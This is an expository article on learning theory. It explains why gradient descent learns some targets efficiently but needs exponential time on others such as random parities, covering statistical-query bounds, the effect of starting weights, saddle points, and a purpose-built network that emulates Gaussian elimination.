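# Why gradient descent learns some neural network problems quickly and needs exponential time for others

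## Gradient descent, running time and what a separation proves

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which aims to lower the network's error on examples. On some learning problems it finds a good network within a few thousand steps. On others it makes no visible progress. For some of these, theorists have proved that the number of steps must grow exponentially with a quantity such as the number of inputs, even though a small network with the right weights would solve the problem perfectly. These proofs belong to learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs.

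### Networks, losses and steps

A network with one hidden layer takes d input numbers, written together as x, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each term is a neuron. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number of neurons m is the width. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next, and the number of layers is the depth. All the adjustable numbers together are the parameters, θ, and large language models have billions of them. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ye (2026) defines the architecture as the neurons, the connections between them and the activation functions, before the parameters have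 values. A fully connected network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and five neurons and a single output has 16 + 25 + 6 = 47 parameters.

The target function is the rule that produces the labels the network should predict. A loss measures how far a prediction f(x) lies from the label y. The squared loss is ½(f(x) − y)²; many proofs use the simpler correlation loss −f(x)y. Averaging the loss over the whole distribution of inputs gives the population loss L(θ). Its gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, each recording how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeats the update

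θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. Nobody has the whole distribution to hand, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a batch of b examples at each step. The starting values are random, usually independent Gaussian numbers. Neurons that began with identical weights would receive identical gradients and remain copies of one another, so some randomness is necessary, and theorems about training therefore hold with high probability over the starting point.

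### Counting the cost

The running time of SGD is, up to a constant factor, the number of steps times the batch size times the number of parameters. It grows only linearly with the number of parameters because backpropagation computes the entire gradient exactly in a constant multiple of the time needed to evaluate the function once. In a fully connected network, one evaluation takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. Estimating the gradient by nudging each of n parameters in turn would take n + 1 evaluations. The survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) traces the backpropagation result to Soviet work on fast automatic differentiation. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) also defines SGD by its number of updates, batch size and parameter count.

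The product of network size, training steps and number of examples matters because a learner can often trade one factor for another. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) proved a lower bound for gradient training whose main term is the number of parameters times the number of steps, divided by τ², where τ is the precision of the gradient estimates. Reaching precision τ takes about 1/τ² examples. A wider network or more data can therefore make up for fewer steps. For the same reason, showing that a network learns in one step says little about running time if the network has 2^d neurons.

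Learning theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input size d. The test is coarse, since d^10 counts as efficient though it is impractical, and 2^(d/1000) counts as inefficient even though it is fast enough for inputs of a few thousand numbers. But the result does not depend on details such as the constant in backpropagation or whether a batch has d or d² examples. For d = 100, d^3 is a million operations, the superpolynomial d^(log2 d) is about 2 × 10^13, and 2^d is about 10^30. At a billion operations per second, these take a thousandth of a second, five and a half hours, and about forty trillion years.

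"Exponential" also needs an object. Three come up often:

- Input size is the usual one. A time of d^k is polynomial in d as long as k stays fixed, but exponential in k.
- Depth is another. A time that doubles with every layer reaches 10^15 at fifty layers, whatever the number of inputs.
- The last is the number of digits of accuracy. If the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, six correct digits take a million steps and each further digit multiplies the count by ten. If the loss halves at every step, twenty steps are enough for six digits.

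Gaining digits of accuracy slowly is a much less serious problem than the other two. Ye remarks that practitioners may well prefer the method with the worse long-run rate because it reaches a usable answer sooner.

### Four reasons a network fails to learn

A training run can fail for several reasons, only one of which concerns gradient descent. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) distinguishes what a network can express, how many examples it needs, and how long training takes. The last question covers two different situations, so there are four possible obstacles in all.

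The network may be unable to represent the target. A single linear layer, for example, cannot compute the product of two inputs that are each +1 or −1. One hidden layer can represent any function of d bits, but a network able to represent all of them needs a size exponential in d. Smaller networks suffice for targets that a computer can evaluate quickly. Livni and colleagues show that networks of depth proportional to T and size proportional to T² can express everything computable in T operations. Those networks may have to be deep, so shallow networks may still be unable to represent these targets.

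Learning may fail because there are too few examples. For networks with threshold activations, which output 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the number of examples needed grows only about linearly with the number of connections. Hence the function class that contains every fast computation also needs relatively few examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models that write out intermediate steps, with the same caveat that minimising the loss is computationally intractable in general.

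Gradient descent may fail to find a solution even when one exists, the data determine it and another algorithm would find it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives an example. The target is a parity, the product of a subset S of d inputs, each +1 or −1. A ReLU network with |S| + 1 hidden neurons computes it exactly. About d examples are enough to determine S, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly. But gradient descent with a little random noise added to each step needs a number of steps exponential in |S| to make progress with networks of this type.

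Finally, there may be no efficient algorithm at all. Proofs of this need an unproved assumption, usually that some cryptographic scheme is secure. The hardness results that Livni and colleagues review hold even if the learner may output any predictor, so they are much stronger than the NP-hardness of finding the best weights for one fixed architecture.

A larger network helps if the old one could not represent the target, more examples help if there were too few, and a different architecture or algorithm helps if gradient descent was the obstacle. The loss curve alone is rarely enough to distinguish these cases. Writing down good weights by hand is a more useful test, because it shows that the network can represent the target even if training would never find those weights.

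### What a separation has to contain

A separation is a pair of theorems. The upper bound guarantees that one method reaches a stated error in polynomial time. The lower bound guarantees that another method needs much more time to reach that error on the same inputs and labels. The two methods may be two architectures trained in the same way, or gradient descent and a different algorithm. Other separations compare one method on two targets.

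A separation needs both theorems. If one architecture provably learns a task but nobody has proved that its rival fails, the rival may be just as fast and only harder to analyse. If the only proof is that one architecture fails, every other method may fail too. Experiments cannot establish the lower bound, because a run that has stalled for a million steps may still succeed later. Edelman and colleagues, for example, recorded training curves in which performance on new data improved late and abruptly.

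Many lower bounds show that, for every algorithm, some target in a family is hard. This leaves open whether any particular target is hard. As Shoshani and Shamir point out, for one fixed target there is always a trivial "algorithm" that succeeds by ignoring the data and returning that target. A lower bound for a single target therefore has to specify the kind of network, the starting distribution and the update rule, and its conclusion does not automatically carry over to others. Bounds also differ in what they count as learning. The strongest lower bounds rule out doing even slightly better than guessing, and the strongest upper bounds reach an error near zero. Showing that one method cannot reach near-perfect accuracy and that another does slightly better than chance would not separate the two.

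### Parities as a basis

Much of the lower-bound theory uses parities to measure other functions. Let x be a uniformly random string of d inputs, each +1 or −1. For a subset S of the inputs, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in S, or 1 if S is empty. There are 2^d parities, one for each subset. The correlation of two functions f and g is the average E[f(x)g(x)].

Two different parities have correlation zero. In the product χ_S(x)χ_T(x), any input that belongs to both sets appears squared and contributes 1. What remains is the product of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the sets. There is at least one such input, it is +1 and −1 equally often, and so the average vanishes. The correlation of a parity with itself is 1. Functions on d such inputs form a space of dimension 2^d, so the 2^d parities are an orthonormal basis for it: every function is a weighted sum of parities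 in exactly one way, and the weight on χ_S is the correlation E[f(x)χ_S(x)], the Fourier coefficient of f at S. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the majority vote of three inputs as an example:

majority(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squares of the four coefficients add up to 1. By Parseval's identity, the squared correlations of f with all 2^d parities sum to the mean square E[f(x)²], which is 1 here. The identity holds because when we write f as a sum of parities, square it and take the average, the cross terms vanish by orthogonality.

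Many of the lower bounds use a consequence of Parseval's identity. Any function with values between −1 and 1 has a mean square of at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of size τ or more with it. When τ = 0.01 and d = 100, that is at most 10,000 of the roughly 10^30 parities.

### Statistical queries

In the statistical query (SQ) model, a learner receives estimates of averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s to design algorithms that tolerate noisy labels, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) sets out the definitions. The learner submits a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. An idealised data source, called the oracle, may return any number within τ of the average E[q(x, y)], including the one least helpful to the learner.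 An SQ algorithm is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, computes each q in polynomial time and never needs a tolerance smaller than one over a polynomial. With about log(k/δ)/τ² examples per query, real data can replace the oracle for k queries with overall failure probability δ.

A step on the population loss fits this model directly. For the squared loss, the gradient entry for a parameter θᵢ is

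E[f(x) ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ] − E[y ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ].

The first average does not involve the labels, so a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it without help. The second is the correlation between the label and a function of x, which is a query once one rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. One step with p parameters therefore amounts to p queries, and the tolerance plays the part of sampling error, as *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) also explains. Queries of the form E[y h(x)] are called correlational. Restricting a learner to them costs nothing when labels are ±1 and the input distribution is known, because

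q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½y[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)],

and the labels enter only through the second term.

Lower bounds in the model count how many targets a query can rule out. The SQ dimension of a family is the largest D for which the family contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D in size. By a 1994 theorem of Avrim Blum and colleagues, which Reyzin presents, a learner with tolerance τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries to learn such a family. The oracle can answer zero to each correlational query, and each answer eliminates few candidates because a query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² of the D functions. If gradient descent takes T steps of p queries each, with a batch of b ≈ 1/τ² examples, the theorem becomes a bound on running time, with T × p × b at least roughly D/2. For the family of all parities D is 2^d, which recovers Kearns's result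 that parities are exponentially hard for SQ algorithms.

The SQ model covers many algorithms. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) names just one known algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination, which solves parities. But the model matches training less closely than the formula suggests, because actual SGD processes individual examples and its errors are random, while the oracle's may be adversarial.

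### Two ways of getting stuck

Researchers used to worry mainly that training would get stuck in bad local minima, points where every small change of the weights raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. Livni and colleagues cite a result that even a single neuron with a non-convex activation function can have exponentially many of them. But if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, training only the output layer, with random weights in the earlier layers, is typically enough to fit every label. Training that layer is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. A network this large will overfit, but this suggests that local minima become less of an obstacle as networks grow.

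The exponential lower bounds mostly come from a different situation, in which the loss is almost flat and the gradient carries almost no information about the target. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) consider a family H of mutually uncorrelated targets. They show that, at any fixed weights θ, the variance of the population gradient over the choice of target is at most G²/|H|, where G² bounds the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For the squared loss, this again follows from Parseval's identity. Each gradient entry depends on the target only through one correlation, the squares of those correlations over the whole family have a bounded sum, and averaging over the family divides that sum by |H|. With 2^d targets, the gradient at a given point is nearly the same whichever of them produced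 the labels.

This explains why the usual remedies do little. Restarting from new random weights almost always lands in another uninformative region, and because the bound holds for every architecture, adding layers doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. Flatness can also come from the activation function. A threshold activation has zero derivative almost everywhere, which stops gradient descent whatever the target. The same paper gives an example of this kind where a different update rule, still using only local information, solves the problem efficiently.

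The argument depends on gradients having limited precision. A learner with exact arithmetic and an enormous step size could in principle amplify a gradient difference of size 2^(−d/2). The theorems therefore assume some error in each gradient, either adversarial or random. Without this assumption, a tiny gradient difference would not imply that gradient descent fails. The assumption is fairly realistic, since for large d the error can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

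## Parity of many bits

The parity of a large, unknown subset S of the d input bits is the standard example of a target that gradient descent cannot learn from uniformly random inputs. A randomly chosen S contains about half of the bits.

Gaussian elimination can find S quickly. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, the label is the sum of the bits in S, modulo 2. Let sᵢ be 1 if input i is in S and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns s₁ to s_d. For example, if there are three inputs and the strings 100, 110 and 011 all have label 1, then s₁ = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₂ + s₃ = 1, so S consists of inputs 1 and 3. For any d, Gaussian elimination adds equations to one another until each contains a single unknown. This takes about d³ operations, or a million for d = 100, and d + 10 random examples determine S with probability above 99.9%.

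Gaussian elimination is easily disrupted by wrong labels, because adding one equation to another can spread the error. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong at random, the best algorithm that Reyzin describes takes 2^(O(d/log d)) steps, only slightly better than exponential. Without such errors the problem is easy, so any difficulty for gradient descent comes from gradient descent itself.

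### What the gradient contains

For any network f and the correlation loss −f(x)χ_S(x), the population gradient's entry for the parameter θᵢ is

−E[gᵢ(x)χ_S(x)], where gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ.

Because gᵢ does not depend on S, the entry is minus the Fourier coefficient of gᵢ at S. By Parseval's identity, the square of the entry, averaged over all 2^d subsets S, is E[gᵢ(x)²]/2^d. If gᵢ stays between −1 and 1, this average is at most 2^(−d), so a typical entry has size 2^(−d/2) or less.

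The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is a common choice for labels y = ±1. While the output f(x) lies between −1 and 1, this loss equals 1 − y f(x), and its gradient is exactly that of the correlation loss. Outside that range a little more work is necessary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat any loss of the form r(y f(x)) whose slope r′ is at most 1 in size. Since y is +1 or −1, the label enters the gradient through

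y r′(y f) = ½[r′(f) − r′(−f)] + ½y[r′(f) + r′(−f)].

The first term does not involve the label, so it is the same for every parity. The second is the label times a function of x, so Parseval's identity again gives the same bound.

For d = 30 there are about a billion parities, and a typical gradient entry is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. For d = 100 it is at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. SGD estimates each entry from a batch of b examples, with a random error of about 1/√b. This error shrinks to the size of the entry only when b reaches about 2^d, which is a billion examples for d = 30 and 10³⁰ for d = 100. Even unlimited data would not help much, because single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 with an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a typical entry is smaller than that from about d = 48.

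A larger network does not improve the ratio, because extra parameters increase the total squared signal and the total squared sampling error in the same proportion. A particular gᵢ may happen to correlate strongly with a few parities, but for d = 30, the chance that the parity for a random S has a correlation of 0.01 or more with a given gᵢ is less than one in 100,000.

### From one gradient to a whole run

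The calculation covers one gradient at fixed weights, so it does not prove that training fails. Abbe and Sandon (2020) make this objection to the variance bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. The weights change in response to the target during training, so they might reach values where the gradient is informative. Gradients on single examples also contain much more information than their average, and the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from them.

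*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) gives a proof that accounts for the changing weights. In Kearns's version of the model, queries are yes/no functions, and the oracle returns the probability of "yes" to within a tolerance α. If one query is fixed and the parity is picked at random, the four possible pairs of labels for any two different nonzero inputs are equally likely. The exact answer is therefore an average, over the 2^d inputs, of pairwise independent quantities. Each has variance at most 1/4, so the variance of the answer over the choice of parity is at most 1/2^(d+2).

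If the oracle answers every query with the average over all parities, neither the learner's first query nor its answer depends on the target, so the second query doesn't either, and the whole sequence of queries is the same for every parity. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true answer for a random parity differs from this average by more than the tolerance α with probability at most 1/(2^(d+2)α²). For d = 100, a million queries and a tolerance of one in a million, the chance that even one answer is invalid is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Almost every parity is therefore consistent with all the answers the learner has received. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so no prediction rule can be accurate for more than one parity.

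This argument does not rely on any unproved assumption about computation. Kearns also showed that statistical queries are enough to learn practically every class of targets then known to be efficiently learnable from examples, with parity as the notable exception.

The objection about single examples is harder to answer. Reyzin presents a 2005 theorem by Ke Yang for an oracle without adversarial errors, which draws a fresh sample for each query and returns the plain average. With this oracle, learning parities still takes a total number of examples proportional to 2^d. But SGD computes all its gradient entries from the same batch. With a batch of one, the entries together can reveal the whole example, and a network built to emulate Gaussian elimination can learn parities from such examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026)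 points to other problems where statistical-query bounds provably mispredict the resources that ordinary gradient methods need. One is tensor PCA, the recovery of a hidden direction from a noisy array of numbers.

The argument covers more than parities within these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound for targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a fixed periodic function, v is an unknown vector of length r and the inputs have a smooth distribution. The variance of the gradient is exponentially small in d and r. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to any family of almost pairwise independent targets, with any regular network and loss, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned.

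The last condition, that the inputs are uniform, matters because biased inputs can reveal S. Suppose each of 30 inputs equals +1 with probability 95%, so that its mean is 0.9, and S has 15 elements. The label's correlation with an input is then 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 if the input is in S and 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 if it is not. Tens of thousands of examples are enough to tell these values apart, and so to find S one input at a time. With uniform inputs, both correlations are zero.

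### Experiments with random parities

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the prediction. For each input size d, they chose a random subset S and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, using the hinge loss. For d = 30, that is 300 neurons and about 9,600 parameters. They had proved that slightly more than 3d/2 neurons can compute any parity, so the network was several times larger than necessary. As d grew, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell. Around d = 30, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

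This agrees well with the estimate that one informative gradient at d = 30 requires a billion examples. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the experiment used ordinary SGD, which the statistical-query theorem does not strictly cover. The experiment alone could not rule out success after a much longer run.

The random choice of S is essential here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a fixed, known parity can be easy to learn. For example, a suitable LSTM (a recurrent network that processes its inputs in sequence) can learn the full parity, which is the product of all d inputs.

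### Hardness of one fixed parity

Kearns's theorem does not specify which parities a given algorithm fails on, so it does not rule out that a standard network can learn a particular one, such as the parity of all the input bits.

For fully connected networks, a symmetry argument narrows this gap. The random starting weights have the same distribution for every input bit, so all parities of a given size are equally hard to learn. With d = 100, there are about 10²⁹ subsets of size 50, enough for a strong lower bound. But there are only 4,950 subsets of size 98 and one of size 100, so the argument gives almost no bound for those sizes. In practice, the full parity is no easier for standard networks to learn than smaller parities.

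Shoshani and Shamir prove a lower bound for each individual parity. Their network f has one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, and they use the correlation loss F(θ) = −E[f(x)χ_S(x)]. This loss is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly.

A ReLU network can compute the parity of the bits in a set S with only |S| + 1 neurons because the parity depends only on the sum of those bits. The sum takes |S| + 1 different values, and a combination of ReLU neurons can produce any chosen output at each value.

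Training starts from independent Gaussian weights with variance σ². Each step moves along the exact population gradient with step size η and then adds fresh Gaussian noise, also with variance σ². The theorem requires d ≥ 30 and

|S| ≥ 72 · max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}.

After T steps, |F(θ)| is below exp(−|S|/18), except with probability at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·exp(−|S|/18). Gradient descent can therefore make real progress only if T or η/σ is exponential in |S|.

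The proof starts from the gradient for one neuron's input weights, which is

−u E[χ_S(x)·1{w·x + b > 0}·x].

The neuron's output weight is u, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without the factors u and x, and with b = 0, the expression is the Fourier coefficient at S of a weighted majority vote, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum w·x is positive. For equal weights, as in the majority of three inputs, this coefficient shrinks only like 1/√|S|, but Shoshani and Shamir show that it is exponentially small for nearly all Gaussian weight vectors.

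Their trick is to write the square of the coefficient as an average over two independent inputs x and y, and then average over w first. The probability that w·x and w·y are both positive depends only on the angle between x and y. One can expand it as a power series in x·y/d. Set zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ, which is again a random sign. The term of power j is then a multiple of

E[∏_{i∈S} zᵢ · ((z₁ + … + z_d)/d)^j].

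This average is zero unless the second factor supplies every zᵢ in S at least once, so all terms with j < |S| are zero. The remaining terms are tiny because x·y/d is usually close to zero. The mean square of the coefficient is therefore less than 6·exp(−|S|/4).

The gradient is large at some weights, such as equal ones, so the proof must also show that training is unlikely to reach them. Shoshani and Shamir compare real training with an altered process that replaces the gradient by zero whenever its length is at most ε = exp(−|S|/18). Because training is noisy, this small change alters the probability of any event by at most εη√T/(2σ). In the altered process, the weights follow a pure random walk until they reach a region with a large gradient. The walk's position at each step has a Gaussian distribution, which gives that region probability at most ε. With high probability, the walk stays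 out of the region for all T steps and ends at weights no more useful than random ones.

The theorem's constants are large. For n = d = 2,000, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps, |S| must be at least 1,708 for the theorem to apply. With σ = 0.01, the minimum falls to about 1,045. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training fail at d = 30, where a random subset has about 15 elements. The theorem therefore proves the exponential growth but gives no usable estimate of the size at which training starts to fail. It also assumes more noise than normal training has. After 1,000 steps, the noise alone has spread each weight over a range about 32 times as wide as at the start.

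The proof also restricts the choice of loss, because it needs the distribution of the weights to stay almost spherically symmetric, and the squared loss creates interactions between neurons that can break this symmetry. Shoshani and Shamir handle the squared loss only for a single ReLU neuron. For even |S| of at least 4, some choice of the neuron's weights lowers the loss from 1 to 1 − 1/(8|S|²), but training leaves the loss exponentially close to 1. They leave open the cases of wider networks with the squared loss and of SGD, whose noise depends on the weights and is not symmetric.

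### The starting weights

The difficulty depends on the Gaussian starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent learns the full parity in polynomial time on the same kind of network when each input weight starts at +1 or −1 at random.

A change of variables shows why gradient descent can learn full parity when the hidden neurons have weights of ±1. For a neuron with weights wᵢ, let zᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. The neuron's weighted sum becomes z₁ + … + z_d, an unweighted sum of random signs, and the full parity of x equals the full parity of z up to a sign that depends only on w. Every neuron therefore has the same correlation with the target, up to sign. The squared correlation is about 1/d, whereas for most neurons with Gaussian weights it is exponentially small. One gradient step on the output layer gives each neuron an output weight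 of the correct sign. Abbe and colleagues prove that about d⁴ ReLU neurons are then enough for perfect accuracy, or about d² if the activation is a ReLU capped at a constant. A similar argument works for parities that leave out a constant number of inputs.

They also prove that training fails from Gaussian starting weights for every parity of at least d/2 inputs. With the correlation loss and noise that may be much weaker than in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, the accuracy stays within an exponentially small distance of 50% for any subexponential width and number of steps. The two results on the full parity differ only in the starting weights. A statistical-query bound could not separate them, because the full parity is a single known target, which is trivial to learn in that model.

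Between the two extremes, Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the ±1 weights. Learning provably succeeds for s up to a constant times 1/d and provably fails once s exceeds some constant. In experiments, they used plain SGD with the hinge loss and batches of 64 to train a network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU neurons. At d = 50, the network learned something for s = 0.1 and 0.2, and its accuracy declined as s grew. At d = 100, 150 and 200, it failed to learn even at those small values of s. It also failed at d = 50 when a fraction of the ±1 weights were set to zero, or when the weights were chosen from −2, −1, 1 and 2. The exception is therefore narrow, and the experiments also suggest that the failure extends to deeper networks, the hinge loss and plain SGD, none of which the fixed-parity theorems cover.

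### Local minima and saddle points

An almost flat loss doesn't rule out bad local minima, so training might still end in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that bad minima explained their training failures. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) describe a setting where bad minima provably don't cause the failure.

In a tree tensor network, each node of a tree receives vectors from the nodes below it, multiplies their entries together in all combinations and passes weighted sums of the products upwards. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, a node that combines two such vectors into a third has eight weights. Suitable weights make it compute any logic gate on two bits. A balanced tree of n − 1 exclusive-or gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, computes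 the parity of n bits. Other choices of gates give the parity of any subset. Kearns's theorem therefore applies, and gradient descent needs superpolynomially many steps to learn the whole family of parities.

Yet Furman and colleagues prove that, for the squared loss and any target the tree can represent, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum. Weights are minimum-norm if no weights with a smaller sum of squares compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps preserves this property. From any weights that do not solve the task, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing. Furman and colleagues checked the theorem about minima with the proof assistant Lean.

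That leaves saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. Furman and colleagues examine the full parity at the point where every weight equals ½. There the tree outputs ½ for each of the two possible answers, whatever the input. They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, meaning that moving a small distance ρ away lowers the loss by at most a constant times ρ^(n/2+1). For n = 64 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is a constant times 10⁻³³.

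The exponent comes from the structure of the tree. The loss can fall only if the output becomes correlated with the parity of all n bits. Each of the n/2 bottom nodes receives two of the bits, but its output does not depend on them at this saddle, so each node has to change. The root also has to change so that it begins to distinguish the two answers. The first possible decrease in the loss is therefore a product of n/2 + 1 small changes.

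The result concerns one saddle, and Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from random weights passes close to it. Their theorems also do not transfer to ReLU networks, some of which have bad local minima. Even for tree tensor networks, they show that such minima can reappear when their conditions are dropped. But their example does show that a family of targets can be provably hard for gradient descent even when the loss landscape has no bad local minima.

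## A purpose-built network that learns parity

Standard networks with Gaussian starting weights need exponentially many steps to learn the parity of many bits, but Abbe and Sandon construct a network on which plain SGD, with one example per step, learns the parity of an unknown subset of d bits from about 2d examples. Each label reveals at most one bit of information, so no method can learn the parity from many fewer than d examples. For d = 30, their network needs about 60 examples, whereas the ReLU network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stayed at chance for as long as they could train it.

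The theorem covers far more than parity. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns a class of targets from examples with accuracy α, then there is a polynomial-size network on which SGD also reaches accuracy α, up to an error that vanishes as d grows. One can compute the network's starting weights in polynomial time without knowing the target. Abbe and Sandon had stated a first version in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018). *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) contains the related result that if any algorithm finds good weights for a given network, gradient descent finds the same weights on a larger, handcrafted extension of it.

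### Weights as memory, gradient steps as writing

A learning algorithm that reads examples one at a time combines each example with the contents of its memory and writes new values to the memory. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the new values. To run such an algorithm, the network needs a circuit that training leaves intact and a memory that training changes in a controlled way.

The circuit uses an activation function that is flat for large inputs. It equals 2 above 3/2, −2 below −3/2, and x³ between −1 and 1, with smooth joins. Let an output of 2 mean "true" and −2 mean "false". A neuron that adds the outputs of two others and subtracts 2 computes AND, because the result is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. Adding 2 instead gives OR, and a single weight of −1 gives NOT. All these results are at least 2 in absolute value, so the neurons always operate where the activation's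 derivative is zero. The gradient for every weight leading into the circuit is therefore exactly zero, so the flatness that usually prevents learning keeps SGD from changing these weights.

The network stores each bit of memory as the sign of one weight, at the start of a chain of neurons that leads to the output. The circuit can use a control neuron to exactly cancel the chain's signal at one neuron. That neuron's input is then 0, where its activation x³ has zero slope, so no weight in the chain changes. When the circuit stops cancelling the signal, a wrong answer from the network produces a gradient on every weight in the chain.

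Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that this single step turns each weight w into −w. Each neuron in the chain cubes its signal, so the chain's contribution C to the output depends on its weights through the powers 1, 3, 9 and so on, counting back from the output. The derivative of C with respect to a weight with power q is qC/w. Changing w to −w takes a step of size 2w, so w² must be proportional to q. This holds along the whole chain if each weight is √3 times as large as the next one toward the output. The learning rate is far too high for ordinary training because it is chosen to overshoot the minimum.

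With the squared loss, the gradient is zero whenever the answer is right, so the network can write to its memory only when its answer is wrong. While it collects examples, the circuit therefore takes a random bit r as a guess at the label, prepares to store the input together with r, and outputs the opposite of r. If the label is r, the answer is wrong and the gradient step stores a correct example. Otherwise the answer is right and nothing changes. Each example has a 50% chance of being stored, regardless of its input and label, so the stored examples follow the right distribution. This method needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

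For parity, the memory holds d + 1 bits for each of d examples, plus a small counter, or 935 bits for d = 30. When a new input arrives, the circuit checks whether it is a sum, modulo 2, of stored inputs. If so, its label must be the sum of their labels, also modulo 2. For example, if 100 and 110 are in memory, both with label 1, then 010 is their sum and must have label 1 + 1 = 0. If the new input is not such a sum, the network tries to store it. Once the memory holds d independent inputs, every answer is correct and the weights stop changing.

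The network is polynomial in size but impractically large. Abbe and Sandon calculate that it needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, because each chain cubes a small signal several times and the contributions must add up to exactly ±1. An activation that raised its input to the power 11/9 instead of 3 would reduce the minimum to about 1,000.

A second version of the construction tolerates noise that shifts each weight by up to 1/(d²T) at every step, where T is the number of steps. Each memory unit changes only once, and the network outputs ½ while it is learning. The derivative of the squared loss is then −1 for a label of 1 and 3 for a label of −1, so a step turns a weight w into 2w or −2w, and the sign records the label.

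### Batch size and precision

The construction depends on seeing individual examples. Abbe and Sandon prove an analogue of Kearns's lower bound for parities when training instead uses the population gradient plus a little Gaussian noise. Their bound holds for every network of polynomial size and any starting weights. For large d, even with noise variance as small as 2^(−d/10), the accuracy stays within 2^(−d/10) of 50% for up to 2^(d/10) steps, unless the learning rate or the gradients are exponentially large.

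Practical training falls between these extremes, with batches of many examples and gradients of limited precision. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, determine what SGD can do in most of this range. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard model of learning from individual examples. In their setting, each entry of an example's gradient lies between −1 and 1. SGD averages the entries over a batch of b examples and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ, with an error of at most ¾ρ. They prove two conditions:

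- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, with only a polynomial increase in cost.
- If bρ² > C log(Tp/δ), SGD is no stronger than a statistical-query algorithm that makes Tp queries with tolerance ρ/8. Here p is the number of parameters, δ is the extra error allowed and C is a constant.

SGD can simulate any statistical-query algorithm at every batch size, so it is never weaker than that model.

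If ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001, SGD can simulate any learner for batches of up to 127 examples. For the other condition, with a million steps, a million parameters and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 32 and 1/ρ² is about a million. With C = 1, the batch would therefore have to exceed about 34 million examples before Kearns's lower bound for parities applied to every network. Between 128 and 34 million examples, the theorems do not determine how strong SGD is. Both limits rise with finer precision. At single precision, with ρ = 2⁻²⁴, the first condition allows batches of about two million.

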